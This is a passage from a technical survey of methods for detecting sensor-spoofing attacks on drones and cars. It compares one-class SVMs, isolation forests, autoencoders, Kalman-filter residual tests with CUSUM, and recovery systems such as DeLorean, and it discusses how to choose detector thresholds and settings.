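With the Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1, and the last does not depend on the new reading. The middle term is $-2f(x)$, so the SVDD score is a constant minus twice the one-class SVM's $f$. The two methods also choose the same weights, so with the same settings they accept and reject exactly the same readings, and a paper that compares them this way will find no difference in detection. In the two-reading example at $\gamma = 1$, the squared radius is 0.316. The reading 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.126 and falls inside the sphere, while 2 has a squared distance of 1.298 and falls outside.

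SVDD and the one-class SVM can differ with a kernel for which $k(x,x)$ varies. The simplest such kernel is the ordinary inner product, which leaves the data unchanged. If the training readings are 1 and 2 and neither may be rejected, SVDD accepts only readings from 1 to 2. The one-class SVM accepts any reading of 1 or more, even 1,000, because it only separates the data from zero.

A builder who has examples of anomalies can use them to tighten the sphere around the normal data (Tax and Duin, 2004, *Support Vector Data Description*).

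### Local outlier factor

A single $\gamma$ sets the same distance scale everywhere, which is awkward when some kinds of normal data vary more than others. A drone's readings are tightly packed when it hovers and widely scattered when it flies through gusts. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the dense one. The stray point is closer to its neighbours than the points in the loose cluster are to theirs, so any fixed distance limit that flags it would also flag the loose cluster.

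Their local outlier factor compares the density around a reading with the density around its neighbours. Let $N_k(p)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of a reading $p$, and let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from a neighbour $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The *reachability distance* from $p$ to $o$ is their actual distance $d(p,o)$ or $d_k(o)$, whichever is larger, which smooths out chance differences between very close readings. The local density of $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance:

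$$\text{lrd}(p) = \left( \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \max\{d_k(o),\, d(p,o)\} \right)^{-1}$$

The anomaly score is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to that of $p$:

$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}(o)}{\text{lrd}(p)}$$

Breunig and colleagues prove that the score is close to 1 for a reading deep inside a cluster of fairly even density. A new reading with an average reachability distance of 5 has a score of 5 if its neighbours average 1, and a score of 1 if they also average 5.

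In that second case, the method can miss an attack, because a false reading whose nearest neighbours are rare, scattered manoeuvres can be far from all of them and still score as normal. The method can also give false alarms when readings repeat exactly, as they may on a parked car whose sensor reports in coarse steps. If more than $k$ training readings are identical, their average reachability distance is zero and their density is infinite, so a reading that differs from them even slightly gets an infinite score. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours with distinct values.

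Breunig and colleagues designed the score to find outliers within one dataset, not to judge new readings against a set of normal ones. If a builder applies it directly to a flight log containing an attack, the attacked readings can become one another's neighbours. A 30-second attack scored twice a second gives 60 readings. If these resemble one another and $k$ is 20, they form a cluster, and most could score about 1. A novelty detector should therefore look for neighbours only among stored normal readings, all of which it has to keep and search each time.

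### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) based the isolation forest on the idea that a few random cuts are enough to separate an unusual reading from the rest, so it does not measure distance or density. They report that it also works well when the training data contain no anomalies, as a novelty detector must.

To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the normal readings and picks one of the measurements at random. It then picks a random value between the smallest and largest in the sample, and splits the readings at that value. It repeats this on each part until every reading is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A forest contains many such trees. For a new reading $x$, the detector counts the cuts $h(x)$ along its path through each tree and averages them. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, give the score as

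$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $E(h(x))$ is the average number of cuts, $n$ is the number of readings in each tree's sample and $H(i)$ is approximately $\ln i + 0.577$. With the commonly used sample of 256 readings, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A reading with an average path of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one with an average of 4 cuts scores 0.76.

Each cut uses a single measurement, which causes a systematic error. Hariri and colleagues trained a forest on two clusters, one around (0, 10) and the other around (10, 0). The forest gave low anomaly scores near both clusters, but also near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. They call these empty regions "ghost" clusters. These clusters appear because the cuts bunch together at common values of each measurement and extend across the whole space. A reading where the bunches cross passes through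 many cuts, so it looks normal.

Ghost clusters are a serious problem for detecting sensor attacks, because many attacks make two instruments disagree. Suppose a drone's gyroscope and compass both show no turn in straight flight, and both show 10 degrees per second in a standard turn. The normal clusters are then at (0, 0) and (10, 10), with ghosts at (10, 0) and (0, 10). If interference makes the gyroscope report a turn while the compass shows none, the reading falls in the ghost cluster at (10, 0), where each value is common on its own and only the combination is wrong. Hariri and colleagues remedy this with cuts at random angles, which use several measurements at once. They found no appreciable difference in computing time.

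The algorithm can also miss readings outside the range of its training data. It draws every cut from within that range, as *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) sets out formally, so no cut can separate the largest normal value from anything beyond it. If the forest has trained on speeds of up to 20 metres per second, a reading of 21,000 gets the same score as one of 20, provided the other measurements are the same. The detector will accept both if its threshold is high enough to accept the fastest normal flight. A simple check on the range of each measurement solves this, but the builder has to add it separately.

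### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. One half, the encoder $g$, compresses a reading into fewer numbers, and the other half, the decoder $h$, tries to rebuild the reading from them. With $m$ measurements, the anomaly score is the average squared error of the reconstruction:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad \hat{x} = h(g(x))$$

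*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder trained only on normal data can reconstruct abnormal readings well, even when they are far from all the training data. Detection by reconstruction error relies on the network learning the regularities of normal data and reconstructing anything else badly.

A car with two speed measurements, one from its wheels and one from satellite navigation, shows why. In normal driving the two agree, so an autoencoder can compress them into their average and use that average as the reconstruction of both. It then reproduces (30, 30) perfectly. If an attacker changes one speed and the car reports (30, 20), the reconstruction is (25, 25) and the score is 25, which reveals the conflict. But if both speeds are false and agree, the score is zero, whether the car reports (35, 35) while travelling at 20 metres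 per second or reports (400, 400), a speed no car has ever reached.

The same happens with any number of measurements if the autoencoder is linear. At its best, a linear autoencoder projects a reading onto the directions in which normal data vary most. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then the reconstruction of a centred reading $x$ (a row of numbers with the training average subtracted) is $\hat{x} = xVV^T$. Take any combination of these directions, $a = bV^T$. Since $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

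$$\hat{a} = bV^TVV^T = bV^T = a$$

The reconstruction error is zero however large $b$ is. The autoencoder has learned how the measurements relate to one another but not any limit on their size.

Most autoencoders are non-linear, but many behave linearly outside their training data. They typically use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, so the network acts as a linear one. In simple two-dimensional tests, Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders could reconstruct some areas well outside the data nearly perfectly. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off, mostly avoided this. But when the normal data formed two clusters, a network of sigmoid units reconstructed readings in a band between the clusters better than it reconstructed many normal ones.

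Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its compressed codes and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014. The lowest error for any normal image was 8.47, so any threshold that flagged this image would also have flagged every normal one. Because they searched for the image, the experiment shows that such failures exist but not how often a sensor attack would produce one. Whether the failures appeared also varied with the random starting weights and even from one round of training to the next. A builder with only normal data cannot easily tell whether a particular network has the problem, though Bouman and Heskes recommend checking with the same kind of search.

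Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, extend the explanation to data with several normal patterns. Suppose a car's training data include braking in a straight line and turning at a steady speed, but never braking while turning. A linear autoencoder that reproduces each pattern perfectly must also reproduce their sum, so it gives a combination of hard braking and sharp turning an anomaly score of zero. Yamaç and colleagues call this *join blindness*. A non-linear network could learn to reproduce the two patterns without their combinations, but ordinary training does not favor this, because it minimizes error only on normal readings.

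Making the network compress more doesn't reliably solve the problem. With too little capacity, it may keep only what the normal patterns have in common and lose what is specific to each, so it reconstructs normal readings badly and raises false alarms. Ruff and colleagues explain that an autoencoder with no compression can simply copy its input, while one that can't pass on any information about the reading does best by always outputting the average of the training data. The right amount of compression lies between these extremes, and there are no attack examples to help find it.

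Yamaç and colleagues propose also training the network on disturbed copies of normal readings. The training rewards the network for reconstructing the original reading and penalizes it if the output stays too close to the disturbed copy. This improved detection on standard benchmarks without any examples of anomalies. However, the mathematical guarantee holds only near the disturbances the builder sampled. In the car example, the builder would have to generate disturbances that mix braking with turning, which to some extent brings back the need to imagine attacks in advance.

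### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced, combines a neural network with the sphere of SVDD. In place of a fixed kernel, a network $\phi(x; W)$ with weights $W$ learns to map normal readings close to a centre $c$. The simpler of its two versions minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \|W^{\ell}\|^2$$

The second term, summed over the layers $\ell$ of the network, keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The anomaly score is $\|\phi(x; W) - c\|^2$. After training, the detector needs only the network and the centre, so it doesn't have to store a growing set of support vectors as the one-class SVM does.

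The network can minimize the distance to the centre by ignoring its input. If it outputs $c$ for every reading, all the training distances are zero, and so is the score of every attack. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse" and identify several ways it can happen. If training can move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero and the centre can move to the resulting output. If the layers contain bias terms, constants that do not depend on the input, the network can use them to produce $c$ directly. Units with a bounded output can act as bias terms. The solution is to fix the centre before training, at the average of the untrained network's outputs, and to use a network without bias terms or bounded units.

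These precautions rule out complete collapse, but partial collapse seems possible. If one sensor's readings vary a lot in normal operation, the network can reduce its training distances by ignoring that sensor. A false reading from that sensor would then barely change the score. The formula does not penalize the network for discarding differences that appear only during an attack.

Ruff and colleagues compared the methods on a task close to driving. They trained each method on 780 images of normal stop signs, then tested it on 270 more normal images and 20 that they had altered digitally to fool an image classifier.

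| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.803 |
| Autoencoder | 0.791 |
| Isolation forest | 0.738 |
| One-class SVM | 0.675 |

Deep SVDD's lead over the autoencoder is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.03 for both methods. All the figures are rough because there were only 20 altered signs. Some of the highest anomaly scores also went to genuine signs that were badly cropped or seen at odd angles, which would be false alarms in a car.

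The neural network's advantage also depends on the data. In another test, Ruff and colleagues treated each of ten image types in turn as normal and the rest as anomalies. For handwritten digits, the average AUC was 0.948 for Deep SVDD and 0.913 for the one-class SVM. For small colour photographs, both averaged 0.648, not far above guessing. Image results are weak evidence of which method suits gyroscope or speed data, which have far fewer measurements, closely linked by physics, so tests on drone data are a better guide.

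### Scoring a window instead of an instant

All these methods can score either the readings from a single instant or a window of consecutive readings. For a window, $x$ is all of its readings joined into one long list, so the detector can also respond to their order and how quickly they change.

The two-reading example shows the difference. Suppose that a sensor normally alternates between 0 and 1, and that an attack freezes it at 0. Each frozen reading is identical to a training reading, so a one-class SVM that scores single instants accepts them all. With windows of two readings, the training data become (0, 1) and (1, 0). The squared distance between them is 2, so at $\gamma = 1$ the cut-off is

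$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.568$$

The frozen window (0, 0) is at a squared distance of 1 from each, so $f = e^{-1} = 0.368$ and the detector raises an alarm. Changing the definition of a reading was enough to detect it, without a better algorithm or more data.

A window has to be long enough to include the change that reveals an attack. A slow drift may look flat over half a second, and a replayed recording has the right order and speed except where it starts and ends.

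Longer windows quickly increase the number of measurements. Ten instruments that each take 400 readings a second produce 2,000 numbers in half a second. Ruff and colleagues note that methods such as the one-class SVM often fail with so many measurements unless someone first reduces them to a few useful features. A builder might keep only the average, slope and variance of each instrument's readings over the window. The variance would reveal a frozen sensor, but the three features would miss a change in the order of readings that left them all the same. *Functional Isolation Forest* instead treats the whole window as a curve, so its trees can split on the curve's shape rather than its value at one instant.

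A long window can also dilute the error from a short attack. An autoencoder's score averages the squared error over the whole window, so an attack that disturbs one reading in fifty adds only a fiftieth as much to the score as it would if that reading were scored alone. Some builders may prefer to run a short and a long window side by side, but each window adds its own false alarms.

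## Comparing sensor readings with the vehicle's expected motion

A one-class SVM needs examples to learn that a drone's gyroscope and compass agree during a turn. An engineer can instead write down the law that links them and calculate what each sensor should report. A detector built this way is still a novelty detector, but its model of normal behaviour comes mostly from physics. Akowuah and Kong, who survey such detectors, call a property that a physical system always obeys a *physical invariant*. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves about 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the next satellite fix puts it 12 metres ahead, the readings violate this invariant, even if both positions are ordinary points on the road.

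### Prediction and residual

Lee, Cho and Min (2017), in *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems*, start from the standard linear model of a vehicle:

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + \nu(k), \qquad y(k) = Cx(k) + \omega(k)$$

Here $x$ is the state (position, speed, heading and so on) at step $k$, $u$ is the command to the motors or steering, and $y$ is the list of sensor readings. The matrix $A$ carries the state forward one step, $B$ adds the effect of the command, and $C$ converts the state into the expected sensor readings. The term $\nu$ stands for disturbances such as wind, and $\omega$ for sensor noise.

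For this model, the Kalman filter's residual $r$ and its updated estimate $\hat{x}$ of the state are

$$r(k) = y(k) - C\hat{x}(k), \qquad \hat{x}(k+1) = A\hat{x}(k) + Bu(k) + Kr(k)$$

If the model is right and nobody attacks, the residuals average zero and have the covariance

$$\Sigma = CPC^T + R$$

where $P$ describes the uncertainty in the predicted state and $R$ the sensor noise. The builder can therefore calculate how large a normal residual should be. A residual of 3 metres is alarming if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres and unremarkable if it is 5. Real vehicles do not follow linear equations, so most builders use an *extended* Kalman filter (EKF), which makes a fresh linear approximation around the current estimate at every step.

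The correction step also pulls the estimate towards false readings, which makes an attack harder to detect. Suppose a filter with a gain $K$ of 0.2 tracks a single quantity that should stay constant according to the model. If an attacker adds a constant bias to the readings, the first residual contains all of it. But each correction moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the false value, so after ten corrections only 11% of the bias remains in the residual. A detector has to react before then, or base its predictions on something the attacker has not altered, such as the motor commands or another sensor.

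### Testing one residual or adding up many

The *chi-square test* judges each set of residuals by itself. It combines them into one number, which gives less weight to noisy sensors:

$$g(k) = r(k)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, r(k)$$

With $m$ measurements and normally distributed noise, $g$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, so the builder can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. For a single residual with a standard deviation of 1, $g$ is $r^2$. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 6.63, so the test raises an alarm when the residual is above 2.58 or below −2.58.

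Now suppose that an attack adds a bias of one standard deviation to every residual. The residual must still pass 2.58, and the probability of that is

$$P(Z > 1.58) + P(Z < -3.58) \approx 0.058$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The test catches about 6% of the attacked readings.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, uses the fact that the bias keeps pushing in the same direction. It keeps two running totals, one for residuals that are too high and one for residuals that are too low:

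$$S^+(k) = \max(0,\; S^+(k-1) + r(k) - b), \qquad S^-(k) = \max(0,\; S^-(k-1) - r(k) - b)$$

The detector raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Subtracting the allowance $b$ from each total at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up. With $b = 0.5$, each normal reading lowers a total by 0.5 on average, and the totals keep returning to zero. Under a bias of 1, the upper total rises by 0.5 per reading on average, so it takes about 10 readings to reach a threshold of 5. For example, none of the residuals 1.4, 0.3, 2.1, 0.8, 1.5, 0.6, 1.7 and 1.2 would trigger the chi-square test, but the upper total reaches 5.6 on the eighth.

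The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm, assuming independent, normally distributed residuals. The first row is for no attack, so its alarms are false.

| Constant offset, in standard deviations | Chi-square test on each reading | CUSUM ($b = 0.5$, $\tau = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | About 465 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 38 |
| 1 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

The CUSUM detects small offsets faster than a threshold on single readings and with fewer false alarms, but it is no faster for large offsets. One false alarm per 465 readings is still far too many for a sensor that reports ten times a second, because it means one every 47 seconds. Raising the CUSUM threshold to 10 lengthens that interval to about two hours and only doubles the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation bias, to about 20 readings. This is a much better trade-off between false alarms and delay than raising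 the threshold on single readings.

Lee and colleagues tested a CUSUM detector on a simulated Ford Escape with ten readings a second. They added 10 metres to the satellite position 40 seconds into the drive, and the detector raised an alarm immediately. A jump that large is easy to detect, and they had assumed that any attack would exceed the receiver's normal bias. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) warns that residual detectors respond well to sudden jumps but can go a long time without raising an alarm when a bias grows slowly.

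### Detectors for robots and drones

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) presents a detector for a small two-wheeled robot. The robot's sensors were a wheel encoder (which measures how far each wheel has turned), a LiDAR and an indoor positioning system that tracked the robot externally. After each command, the detector calculates where the robot should be. This prediction needs correcting from time to time, but any of the sensors used to correct it might be under attack.

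One method runs several estimators in parallel, each assuming that a different sensor is clean. Each estimator predicts the robot's motion from its commands, corrects the prediction with the sensor assumed to be clean, and compares the other sensors with the result. If the assumption is wrong, the false readings conflict with the commanded motion, and that hypothesis gets a low likelihood. The detector adopts the most likely hypothesis, runs a chi-square test on the estimated errors of all the other sensors together, and then tests each sensor separately. Because the predicted motion also counts as evidence, this method can identify the one clean sensor of three when the other two report the same false position, whereas a simple majority vote would accept the false position.

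Guo and colleagues ran 20 experiments with a robot, 11 with attacks and 9 without. The detector had an average false-alarm rate of 0.86%, missed 0.97% of attacked moments, and took an average of 0.35 seconds to detect a sensor attack. It measured one false shift of 7 centimetres as 6.9 centimetres. An attacker had to keep the shift in the positioning system under about 2 centimetres to escape detection. The error rates are probably optimistic, because Guo and colleagues chose the detector's settings by comparing results on the same 20 experiments, including those with attacks. The robot also moved at only about 5 centimetres per second across a small room, with far better position data than a drone gets outdoors.

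A year later, *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee et al., 2018) introduced *control invariants*. The model covers both the vehicle and its controller. It uses the autopilot's target angle to calculate the angle the drone should actually reach, including the usual lag. The same linear equations apply to all quadcopters, so the builder needs only a few logged flights to fit the coefficients for a particular drone.

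Choi and colleagues' detector averages the squared difference between predicted and measured angles over a time window. They set the window to the longest lag between model and vehicle in normal missions (2.6 seconds for one quadcopter's roll angle), and the threshold to the largest error in those missions. During a window the model runs on its own predictions, so false readings cannot shift its predictions as they shift a Kalman filter's. The model restarts from the measured state at the end of each window. They applied the method to 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, some real and some simulated. It detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and corrupted control settings, with no false alarms in normal operation.

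*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaces the linear approximation in this design with the 12 nonlinear equations that describe any quadcopter's motion. Logged flights supply only the numbers that differ between drones, such as mass, moments of inertia, and thrust and drag factors. An extended Kalman filter (EKF) makes the predictions, and a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test for each sensor replaces the window.

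Their CUSUM adds the absolute value of the residual, $|r|$, so it needs only one total per sensor. Taking the absolute value makes it less sensitive to a small steady bias, since a bias of one standard deviation raises the average of $|r|$ only from 0.80 to 1.17. But it can also detect errors that alternate in sign and average to zero, as the errors that sound causes in a gyroscope may.

In tests by Quinonez and colleagues, *SAVIOR* raised an alarm 0.2 seconds after a false GPS position reached a drone, and 0.1 seconds after a false lane image reached a small car. On the drone, it caught nearly all attacked readings with a false-alarm rate below 2%. Their own version of the control-invariant method, with a linear model and a 3-second window, needed a rate of about 40% to do the same. This result is compatible with the zero false alarms that Choi and colleagues reported. A threshold set above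 every error in normal flight should produce almost no false alarms on similar flights, but it can miss weak attacks. Quinonez and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate needed to catch those too.

Later work keeps the physical prediction but changes the test. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) feeds sequences of EKF residuals to a transformer, a neural network that relates each point in a sequence to the others. It uses residuals rather than raw readings because the filter has already removed the drone's expected motion from them. In normal flight, this leaves roughly Gaussian noise, in which an attack should be easier to detect.

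### Checking position against other sources

Satellite navigation can be checked more simply, without a model of motors or wind. The satellite position should change by the same distance and in the same direction as the car's speedometer and gyroscope indicate. Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, trained a small neural network to predict the car's displacement from ten consecutive readings of speed and heading. Their basic thresholds are the largest errors in driving without attacks, 1.79 metres for displacement and 2.91 metres per second for speed.

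The pattern of disagreement also indicates the kind of attack. If the GPS speed is zero while the speedometer shows motion, someone is making a moving car appear stationary. Mohammadi and colleagues added three kinds of large attack to recordings of real driving around San Francisco and reported accuracies from 98.6% to 99.96%. Accuracy depends on how much of the test data is under attack, so these figures are a poor guide to false alarms in daily use. The thresholds may also be too tight, because the clean dataset had only 120,000 samples, or 20 minutes of driving at the stated 100 readings a second.

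Speed and heading give only a change in position, so their errors accumulate. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) uses the positions that phones already compute from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, which are less precise than satellite fixes but do not accumulate error. The method fits a smooth path through recent positions from each source, subject to the speed and acceleration that the motion sensors report. It then estimates each path's uncertainty and passes the weighted disagreement between the paths to an anomaly detector. On data that included real spoofing of Android phones at a 2024 test event, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the comparison methods, at a low false-alarm rate.

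This works only if the attacker does not tamper with the other sources. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the attacker may block Wi-Fi and mobile signals but does not forge them or disturb the motion sensors. A drone over open sea may have no network position. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that uses only one 5G base station, both to help detect satellite spoofing and to recover the true position.

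### Finding the attacked sensor and keeping the vehicle flying

A one-class SVM that takes input from all of a drone's sensors produces a single anomaly score. The score may be equally high whether the attack is on the satellite receiver or the gyroscope, but the two attacks require different responses. A drone can navigate by its other sensors for a while without satellite positions, but it may not stay level if it mistakenly discards a working gyroscope. A separate residual for each sensor helps the autopilot identify which one may be under attack.

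Separate tests can also be more sensitive. Suppose a drone has eight independent residuals and an attack shifts one of them by three standard deviations. A single chi-square test on all eight, with a 1% false-alarm rate, detects about 30% of the attacked readings. Eight separate tests with the same overall false-alarm rate detect about 41%. The combined test does better when an attack shifts many residuals slightly.

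An attack on one sensor can also raise another sensor's residual, because the autopilot fuses its sensors. For example, a false gyroscope reading causes an error in the drone's estimated attitude, which the autopilot uses to interpret the accelerometer. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) simulated missions with one to four types of sensor under attack, and flagged as attacked every sensor whose residual passed its threshold. This identified the right sensors in 60% of cases with predictions from *SAVIOR*, and in 56% and 62.5% with two other sources of predictions.

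Their own system, DeLorean, identified the right sensors in 95% of cases. After an ordinary detector raises an alarm, DeLorean measures how abruptly each estimated quantity, such as altitude or roll, has been changing. A *factor graph*, which breaks a large probability calculation into small linked parts, connects these changes to the sensors behind them. DeLorean identifies a sensor as the source when two successive changes in its quantities both exceed a limit, set at the median plus three standard deviations of the normal changes. Since the residual methods used only the latest step, some of the improvement may come from requiring two successive changes and not from the graph.

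The second check also filters out false alarms, because a harmless gust has to trigger both checks before the drone reacts. In 20 attack-free missions per method with a light wind, the residual methods wrongly flagged a sensor as attacked in three or four missions and DeLorean did so in one, though 20 missions are too few to give a reliable ratio.

Once DeLorean has identified the attacked sensors, it recovers in these steps:

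1. It removes those sensors from the control loop.
2. It goes back to the last stretch of flight that it recorded without an alarm.
3. From there, it uses the equations of motion and the logged commands to calculate what the missing quantities should be now.
4. It combines these values with live readings from the remaining sensors and passes the result to a recovery controller, which flies the drone.

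The stored data has to come from before the attack began, not just from before the alarm. Dash and colleagues found that a persistent GPS bias could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, so they record data in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds and discard the window in which the alarm occurs.

They compared this with three earlier methods. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) replaces real sensors with software predictions of their readings. PID-Piper, from Dash's own group, uses a machine-learning controller to compute motor commands that are robust to attacks. The third method treats every sensor as compromised after an alarm and ignores them all. The table shows the share of simulated missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination without a crash or a stall.

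| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | Learned controller (PID-Piper) | Ignore all sensors | Ignore only the attacked ones (DeLorean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

Diagnosis helps most when many sensors still work, and it cannot help when none do. Dash and colleagues falsified a real drone's GPS and accelerometer readings during take-off, when it was meant to climb to 10 metres. The method that ignores every sensor could not determine the drone's altitude and sent it up to 18 metres. With DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path. Across four real vehicles, 92% to 94% of missions succeeded and none ended in a crash.

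Software simulated these attacks by adding biases to the readings, without real sound or radio interference. The tests also assumed that each mission began free of attack and met no obstacles. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) instead restricts the commands. The filter can keep a simplified drone moving at constant altitude safe under an attack on any one of eight measurements, as long as it can always find a safe command.

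### What a physical model adds and what it costs

A physical model mainly helps by taking the vehicle's commands into account. A turn of 10 degrees per second is normal for a drone, so a one-class SVM that reads only the gyroscope will accept it at any time. A residual detector accepts it only if the motors were commanded to turn the drone. A one-class method could also take the commands as input, but it would have to learn from examples how the drone responds to each one.

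The equations of motion still apply to combinations of maneuvers that the logs do not contain, such as braking while turning, which an autoencoder may misjudge. Fitting a few physical constants also takes much less data than learning the patterns of normal driving. But the equations only apply within limits. The car model in *SAVIOR* calculates the car's path from its speed and steering angle, so it would be wrong on ice, where the tires slip.

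Quinonez and colleagues add that a neural network may learn dynamics that no real drone has, and that its alarms are hard to interpret. The first is a real risk, but whether the alarms are hard to interpret depends on how the builder uses the network. For example, Mohammadi and colleagues use a neural network to predict displacement, so an alarm from their detector means that the GPS position moved too far or not far enough.

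Errors in a physical model can look like attacks. The equations in *SAVIOR* leave out wind, and when Quinonez and colleagues simulated a strong gust, the drone's roll no longer matched the prediction and the detector raised false alarms. Adding a simulated wind sensor to the model eliminated these false alarms. Their real flights had no significant wind, so the low false-alarm rate does not show how the detector would behave in windy conditions. A heavier load or a worn propeller could also cause false alarms throughout a flight.

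A CUSUM makes this worse, because it accumulates model errors as readily as an attacker's bias. If the half-standard-deviation offset in the earlier calculation comes from an unmodelled load, the chi-square test's false alarms double, from one per 100 readings to one per 50. The CUSUM's become about 12 times as frequent, from one per 465 readings to one per 38. Raising the allowance from 0.5 to 1 would fix this, but any tolerance for model error also makes attacks harder to detect. On an unloaded drone, a bias of one standard deviation would no longer push the total steadily upwards.

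Finally, equations of motion cannot predict some sensor readings. They cannot predict whether the next street contains a parked van, so an attack that removes the van from a LiDAR scan leaves no residual in the car's motion. *Banshee*, the sound attack on a drone's gimbal, would not leave one in the drone's motion either. To check camera and LiDAR scenes, builders have to compare the sensors with one another or learn from data what normal scenes look like.

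## Choosing thresholds and settings without examples of attacks

Whether a detector learns normal behaviour from logs or calculates it from physics, its builder must choose which measurements to use, how long a window to score, how wide to make the kernel, how large to make a neural network, and where to put the threshold. With any combination of the other settings, the builder can adjust the threshold until 1% of normal windows raise an alarm. Fifty combinations adjusted this way all have the same false-alarm rate, but they reject different abnormal readings, and the normal data don't show which would reject the most attacks. The easiest way to find out is to test them on recordings of known attacks, as builders do in many published drone studies, but this tunes the detector to those attacks.

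Choosing settings by how well they fit normal data can even make a detector worse at catching attacks. The autoencoder that best reconstructs fresh normal flights tends to be a large one, which may reconstruct attacks well too. Knowledge of the vehicle helps with some choices, such as the window length, which Choi and colleagues based on the lag between model and drone. But it helps little with abstract settings such as the kernel width, so researchers have proposed rules that need only normal data.

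### Choosing the kernel width from normal data

These rules describe the Gaussian kernel by its width $s$, where $\gamma = 1/(2s^2)$, so a wide kernel has a small $\gamma$. Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016), in *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, fit SVDD at many widths and record the best value that training reaches each time:

$$V(s) = 1 - \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k_s(x_i, x_j)$$

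$V$ falls as the kernel widens. The peak criterion selects the first width at which its rate of decrease peaks, where the second derivative of $V$ is zero.

The trace criterion, from Chaudhuri and colleagues, first chooses a few landmarks, usually five, at the centres of clusters in the normal data. For each kernel width, it calculates the share of each mapped reading $\phi(x)$ that a combination of the mapped landmarks can reproduce, and averages this share over the training data. This average rises from near 0 for a very narrow kernel to near 1 for a very wide one, and the criterion selects the width at which it rises fastest.

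Both criteria can be worked out by hand for the earlier detector with two training readings, 0 and 1, which accepts a reading of 0.5 only if $\gamma$ is below about 2.4. For the peak criterion, $V(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-1/(2s^2)})$, which falls fastest at $s^2 = 1/3$. This gives $\gamma = 1.5$, so the detector accepts 0.5. For the trace criterion with a single landmark at 0.5, the average share is $e^{-1/(4s^2)}$, which rises fastest at $s^2 = 1/6$. This gives $\gamma = 3$, so the detector rejects 0.5. Neither method is meant for so little data, but more data would not remove the underlying problem, because both criteria depend only on the geometry of the normal readings, which cannot determine whether a gap between them is harmless.

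Neither criterion has been proved. Kakde and colleagues found theirs by trying many widths on two-dimensional shapes, such as a banana and a star, and looking for what the widths that gave smooth, close-fitting outlines had in common. The unstated assumption is that such an outline also separates attacks from normal readings.

Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the widths chosen by several methods with the width that gave the best F1 on labelled data. The Shuttle dataset has nine measurements per reading, and Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical plant with 20 kinds of fault, has 41.

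| How the width was chosen | F1, Shuttle | F1, Tennessee Eastman |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Trace criterion | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Artificial outliers | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Peak criterion | 0.81 | 0.15 |

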